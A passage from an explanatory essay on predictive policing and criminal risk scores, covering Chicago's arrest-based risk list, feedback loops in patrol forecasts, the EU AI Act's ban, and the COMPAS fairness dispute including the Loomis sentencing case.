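The later versions also covered far more people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. The fifth version estimated each person's chance of being a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. It used their age at their latest arrest, whether they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, and any gang affiliation. Because the police scored only people they had arrested, scores could go to someone arrested for a minor driving offence but not to a gunshot victim with no arrests.

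Officers misunderstood what a score meant. The police had identified 16.3% of the people with scores as gang members, but one district commander guessed that about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought they all were. The police did not update the scores for nearly two and a half years, so someone who stayed out of trouble during that time kept the same score.

A high score could prompt a visit offering social services, but under police rules the person visited could face harsher charges at their next arrest. The score could also count towards selection for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, and it appeared in arrest reports, which prosecutors and other agencies could read. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported that police had used the scores to pick targets for busts.

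An arrest raised the score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a jury acquitted. The Chicago Office of Inspector General warned that this may have "effectively punished individuals" for crimes they had not been convicted of. A court would have required evidence about a particular crime, but the score let an old suspicion become a reason for new ones. The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. Neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five.

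### How patrols distort the next forecast

The arrests in Chicago are one example of a feedback loop, in which a forecast changes the data used for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how patrols could create such a loop. It models the police records as an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each district.

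Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. Each day a computer randomly picks one district for an officer to patrol. Each district's chance of being picked is proportional to its recorded incidents, so A has a 60% chance. The officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district, and each discovery adds one incident to the records.

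There is a 60% chance that the next discovery will be in A, which would then have 61 of the 101 incidents. There is a 40% chance that it will be in B, leaving A with 60 of the 101. On average, A's new share will be

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 60%.

The same reasoning applies to every later discovery, so the expected share never moves towards the correct 50%. A gets 60% of the patrols because it has 60% of the records, and those patrols find 60% of the new crimes, so each month's data will seem to confirm the forecast.

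In any one city the share would fluctuate at first and then settle. Ensign and colleagues use a known result to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts, here 60 and 40. About 95% of the time it would fall between 50% and 70%. The true crime rate doesn't affect that distribution. If the police tossed a fair coin each day instead, the records would gradually approach an even split.

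Small real differences in crime make the distortion worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district will eventually get all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from two areas of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one area, but the simulation ended up sending 100% there.

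The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who had applied PredPol's method to drug crime. Lum explained in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by the human rights statistics group HRDAG, that such software may amplify biases already present in the justice system. PredPol's developers replied that drug crime was the wrong test. Police find drug offences mostly by looking for them, whereas PredPol forecast crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims tend to report whether or not police are patrolling nearby.

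This reply is partly convincing. In the example with equal crime, adding victims' reports at any fixed weight would eventually bring A's share back to 50%, if people in both districts report crimes equally often. In the Oakland example, giving reports and discoveries equal weight would send about 60% of patrols to the busier area, which is still more than 56.7% but far below 100%.

The condition about equal reporting matters, though, because victims in the United States report fewer than half of violent and property crimes, and The Markup notes that Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely to report than white and richer ones. A forecast based on reports could therefore underestimate crime in wealthy areas, even without a feedback loop. More police on the street may also lead to more reports. And the developers' description did not fit every customer, since Plainfield's forecasts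 included gun crime, some of which police discover themselves.

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. The more likely the computer was to send a patrol to a district, the more of that patrol's discoveries the police should leave out of the data. In the example, they would keep 40% of the discoveries in A and 60% of those in B. The two districts would then add records at equal rates, proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 in A and 0.4 × 0.6 in B. In simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly the right level. However, the correction requires police to know which incidents their patrols discovered, and the crime reports Plainfield supplied did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each one.

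### Whether cleaner data would be enough

In *This is Not Minority Report*, Scannell starts from the activist Shaun King's argument that racist policing produces bad data and therefore racist forecasts. Scannell agrees, but sees that this argument invites the obvious reply that good data would solve the problem. If police could correct every record, critics who had complained only about the data would have no objection left.

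Even if better data had made Chicago's list a perfect forecast of who would be shot, commanders would still have had no plan for protecting anyone, and officers could still have used the list to look for suspects. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, made a similar point about forecasts of where crime will happen when he told The Markup that "the problem with predictive policing is the policing part".

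Such data can also guide development. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts compared crime records with land use and found that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. If a forecast used this way is wrong, a park might go to a neighbourhood that needs it slightly less than another. If a forecast used to direct patrols is wrong, officers might stop and search innocent people. This difference is a strong reason to judge a forecast together with the response it triggers, though cities still need police to deal with immediate violence.

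### What police use now

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-management product, but said it had not bought the code that made the forecasts. SoundThinking had acquired HunchLab, another forecasting company, in 2018. Some police forces had lost interest in the forecasts before Geolitica closed. When it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, they chose the cheapest, which had no automated predictions.

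Britain has continued to pursue crime forecasting, and its plans have become more ambitious. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study that used police and government data to look for characteristics that raise the risk of someone killing. The ministry had renamed the study from the "Homicide Prediction Project" to "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". Officials said it was only research and used data on people with at least one conviction, while Statewatch said the documents also covered victims and sensitive health information. Later that year the government announced plans for a map to forecast where crime would occur across England and Wales, which it wants working by 2030.

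Older British projects faced the same objection about records as Chicago's list. A West Midlands model was meant to steer people away from crime, but a critic of the model argued in the New Statesman that repeated police stops are a poor measure of risk because police stop Black people more often.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. The ban covers the forecasts most like Precrime's, which are about people whom no evidence connects to a crime. It does not cover software that helps a human investigator assess a suspect when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to criminal activity.

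The ban covers only forecasts based "solely" on profiling, so police can still use many systems that combine profiling with other evidence. The Act classes these as "high-risk", which will bring duties such as human oversight. Forecasts of places are generally outside the ban because they do not assess a person, so a European force could still buy something like PredPol. Chicago's first list would be hard to classify. A force that copied it could argue that the ban did not apply because the list forecast victims rather than offenders, or because police staff reviewed the names before sending them out.

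## Risk scores in court and the dispute over fairness

Courts also forecast crime, but mostly for people the police have already arrested. Rearrest is common in that group, so these forecasts avoid the worst of the base-rate problem that makes a citywide search for future killers hopeless. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court. The most disputed scores in the United States come from COMPAS, a product of Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Much of the dispute is about which defendants the tool's mistakes harm, so it is a good test of Maynard's concern for people whom a technology's makers overlook.

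### What goes into a score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. As the Supreme Court of Wisconsin explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Northpointe designed it to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The software uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. These scores rank the defendant against a comparison group, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of another crime.

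Criminal history counts most toward the score, and factors such as drug use and criminal friends count for less. The report on Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, so defendants cannot find out how much each arrest adds to the score. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence.

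Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk assessment tools. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* described how the tools had spread to every stage at which officials decide who can go free, starting with setting bond amounts. Kentucky requires judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, and Indiana's supreme court has encouraged the practice.

### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

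In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly use it to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that a defendant would reoffend. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates.

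| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have scored 5 or more. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score. Some critics thought 5 was too low a cutoff, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the gap in false positives grew to about three to one.

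In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. It mainly argued that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica had also found that about 60% of the people flagged in each group went on to reoffend.

ProPublica and Northpointe grouped the same defendants differently. ProPublica took those who had no new arrest and counted how many COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe took those COMPAS had flagged and counted how many had a new arrest. A Black defendant who will stay out of trouble has good reason to care about ProPublica's number. A judge looking at a score of 8 needs Northpointe's, because the judge doesn't know whether the defendant will be arrested again.

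ProPublica had also mishandled defendants who had been out for less than two years when the records ended, keeping those with a new arrest and dropping those without one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected this, and the overall reoffending rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates hardly changed, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. The correction did more to weaken Northpointe's argument, because combining ProPublica's overall error rates with the corrected reoffending rate gives a positive predictive value of about 52%, down from 61%.

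On the same assumptions, COMPAS would classify 66% of defendants correctly, and labeling every defendant low risk would be correct for 64%. The scores are still informative, since ProPublica found that people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low ones. But that is weak support for locking up any particular person, and the violence score is weaker still, since only 20% of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent crime.

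### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the gap ProPublica found follows from the equality Northpointe defended. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B will reoffend. In each group, a score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
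|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

Northpointe could say that a flag means the same in both groups, and ProPublica could say that harmless people in group A are four times as likely to get one. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) used earlier for the citywide test gives the reason. Solved for the false positive rate *f*, with *b* as the base rate and *s* as the share of reoffenders caught, it becomes

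*f* = *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

If *s* and PPV are the same in both groups, the whole gap in *f* comes from *b*/(1 − *b*), which is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. No adjustment can make all three measures equal while the base rates differ, unless the tool flags nobody wrongly.

The same limit applies to scores that give a probability rather than a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets three conditions. In each group, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should reoffend. People who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who won't.

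A few lines of algebra show the conflict. Let *x* be the average score of people who will not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who will. If the probabilities are accurate, the average score in each group must equal its base rate:

(1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*, which gives *x* = (1 − *y*) × *b*/(1 − *b*).

When *b* differs between the groups, the same *x* and *y* can fit both only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the tool gives every future reoffender a risk of 100% and everyone else a risk of zero. So all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Their result covers any method of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimate.

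### Choosing what to equalise

A county could still decide which measure to equalise. It could keep the positive predictive value equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, but it would then have to flag far fewer Black defendants. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward the tool would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data. The county could instead set a higher cutoff for Black defendants. Chouldechova thinks letting the predictive values differ may be best in some cases, and found that even small differences would make the error rates much easier to balance. But judges would then hold people to different standards by race, and a flag would mean a higher risk for a Black defendant than for a white one.

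The choice should depend on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova showed that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average extra punishment for people in one group who would not have reoffended is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and a 12-month penalty, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. If the flag instead brought drug treatment or help finding work, those Black defendants would get more help than their white counterparts. Northpointe's equality is therefore a reasonable requirement for a tool that allocates services, but it is not enough to make a tool that allocates prison time fair.

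The arithmetic also leaves some criticisms of COMPAS unresolved. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. When she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The remaining gap does not prove prejudice, because COMPAS uses other information, but longer criminal records alone do not explain it.

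All of these figures count a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova points out that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the "false positives" probably did reoffend without getting caught. Unequal policing would distort the comparison further. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The records would show base rates of 30% and 20%. A tool whose predictions matched those records on average would rate the first group as more dangerous, and its makers could cite the base rates to defend the difference. The feedback loops in police data could produce a gap like this, and nobody could tell from arrest records alone that policing had caused it.

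### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them.

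The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

He asked for a new sentencing hearing on the ground that the score had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. He made three arguments:

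- He could not check the score's accuracy, because the formula was secret.
- The score described a group, but he had a right to an individual sentence.
- COMPAS took account of his gender.

In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three. On secrecy, it held that Loomis could check the listed answers and argue that other facts made the score wrong. That reply is weak because a defendant who confirms that he has 12 arrests still cannot tell whether the formula gives them too much weight. Loomis's expert witness also testified that judges did not know which state's population COMPAS was comparing a defendant with. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Other researchers could correct ProPublica's mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code.

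The court did set limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that

- Northpointe has kept the method of weighing the factors secret;
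- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet completed a study checking the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to send him to prison. When the alternative to prison is probation, these are largely the same decision. The warnings are also hard to apply, because a judge who reads that scores may be too high for minority offenders does not learn by how much, and so cannot correct for it.

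The court let the sentence stand because the trial judge said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article, argues that the ruling failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

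### Judging a person by a group

Loomis's second and third arguments rest on an objection much older than COMPAS. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had statistics to justify the difference, but the Court refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about the drinking habits of men and women override equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination.

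The Wisconsin judges avoided that precedent because Loomis had argued only due process. They reasoned that a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women, and the Broward figures support that reasoning. Officials there did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, and ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. The same label therefore overstated the danger from women. But *Craig v. Boren* suggests that accuracy alone may not settle the constitutional question, which the judges in *Loomis* left open.

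The objection goes too far if it is meant to cover all generalisation, because a judge who expects a man with 12 arrests to offend again also relies on what other people with long records have done. The objection is more persuasive when it concerns traits that a defendant did not choose. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for criminal record. Many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, so a score can lengthen a sentence because of youth, which would ordinarily shorten it. This is one reason to keep forecasts out of decisions about how much punishment someone deserves, even for people who do not share the general objection to punishing predicted crimes in Solove's TeachPrivacy essay.

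### Compared with a judge

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin worried that, without risk scores, officials often rely on intuition or habit to decide matters such as how long to supervise an offender. Chouldechova, whose theorem critics of COMPAS often cite, does not want courts to abandon statistical tools. She notes that a large body of research has found them more accurate than professional judgement, and that human decisions may be racially biased too.

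It is less clear whether that holds for COMPAS. California's corrections department commissioned a review in 2007 that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the department's inmates. Three years later, another study for the department used the same kind of paired test as the research on prisoners' brain scans. The general score just reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the violence score did not. ProPublica's figure for the general risk categories in Broward was 0.64.

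In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice who read short descriptions of defendants. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the paper wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict risk, when most of those items only identify an offender's needs, and that the researchers had not checked their results on an independent sample. The correction about inputs matters for describing COMPAS, but it does little to show that its predictions are more accurate. If the score depends on a handful of facts, it is less surprising that ordinary people who know a few facts about a defendant can match it.

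This does not show that judges would do as well. Judges see much more than a short description, and extra details can mislead as well as inform. Their accuracy is also hard to check, because no one can see whether a detained person would have offended if released, just as no one can with the people Precrime arrests. When a court uses risk scores, its accuracy also depends on how people use them. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases, when they know of circumstances that the tool ignores. Those overrides could correct the tool's worst errors or bring back the hunches it was meant to replace, depending on who makes them and why.

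The most defensible use of risk scores may be to keep people out of prison. The American Bar Association has warned that low-risk offenders can become more likely to reoffend when placed among higher-risk ones, and the Wisconsin ruling allows judges to use low scores to divert people who would otherwise go to prison. A mistake would then put the public at some risk, but it would not add to anyone's punishment. The dispute over race would continue, however, because leniency for people with low scores would help white defendants more often. In ProPublica's data, 65% of white defendants had low scores, compared with 41% of Black defendants.
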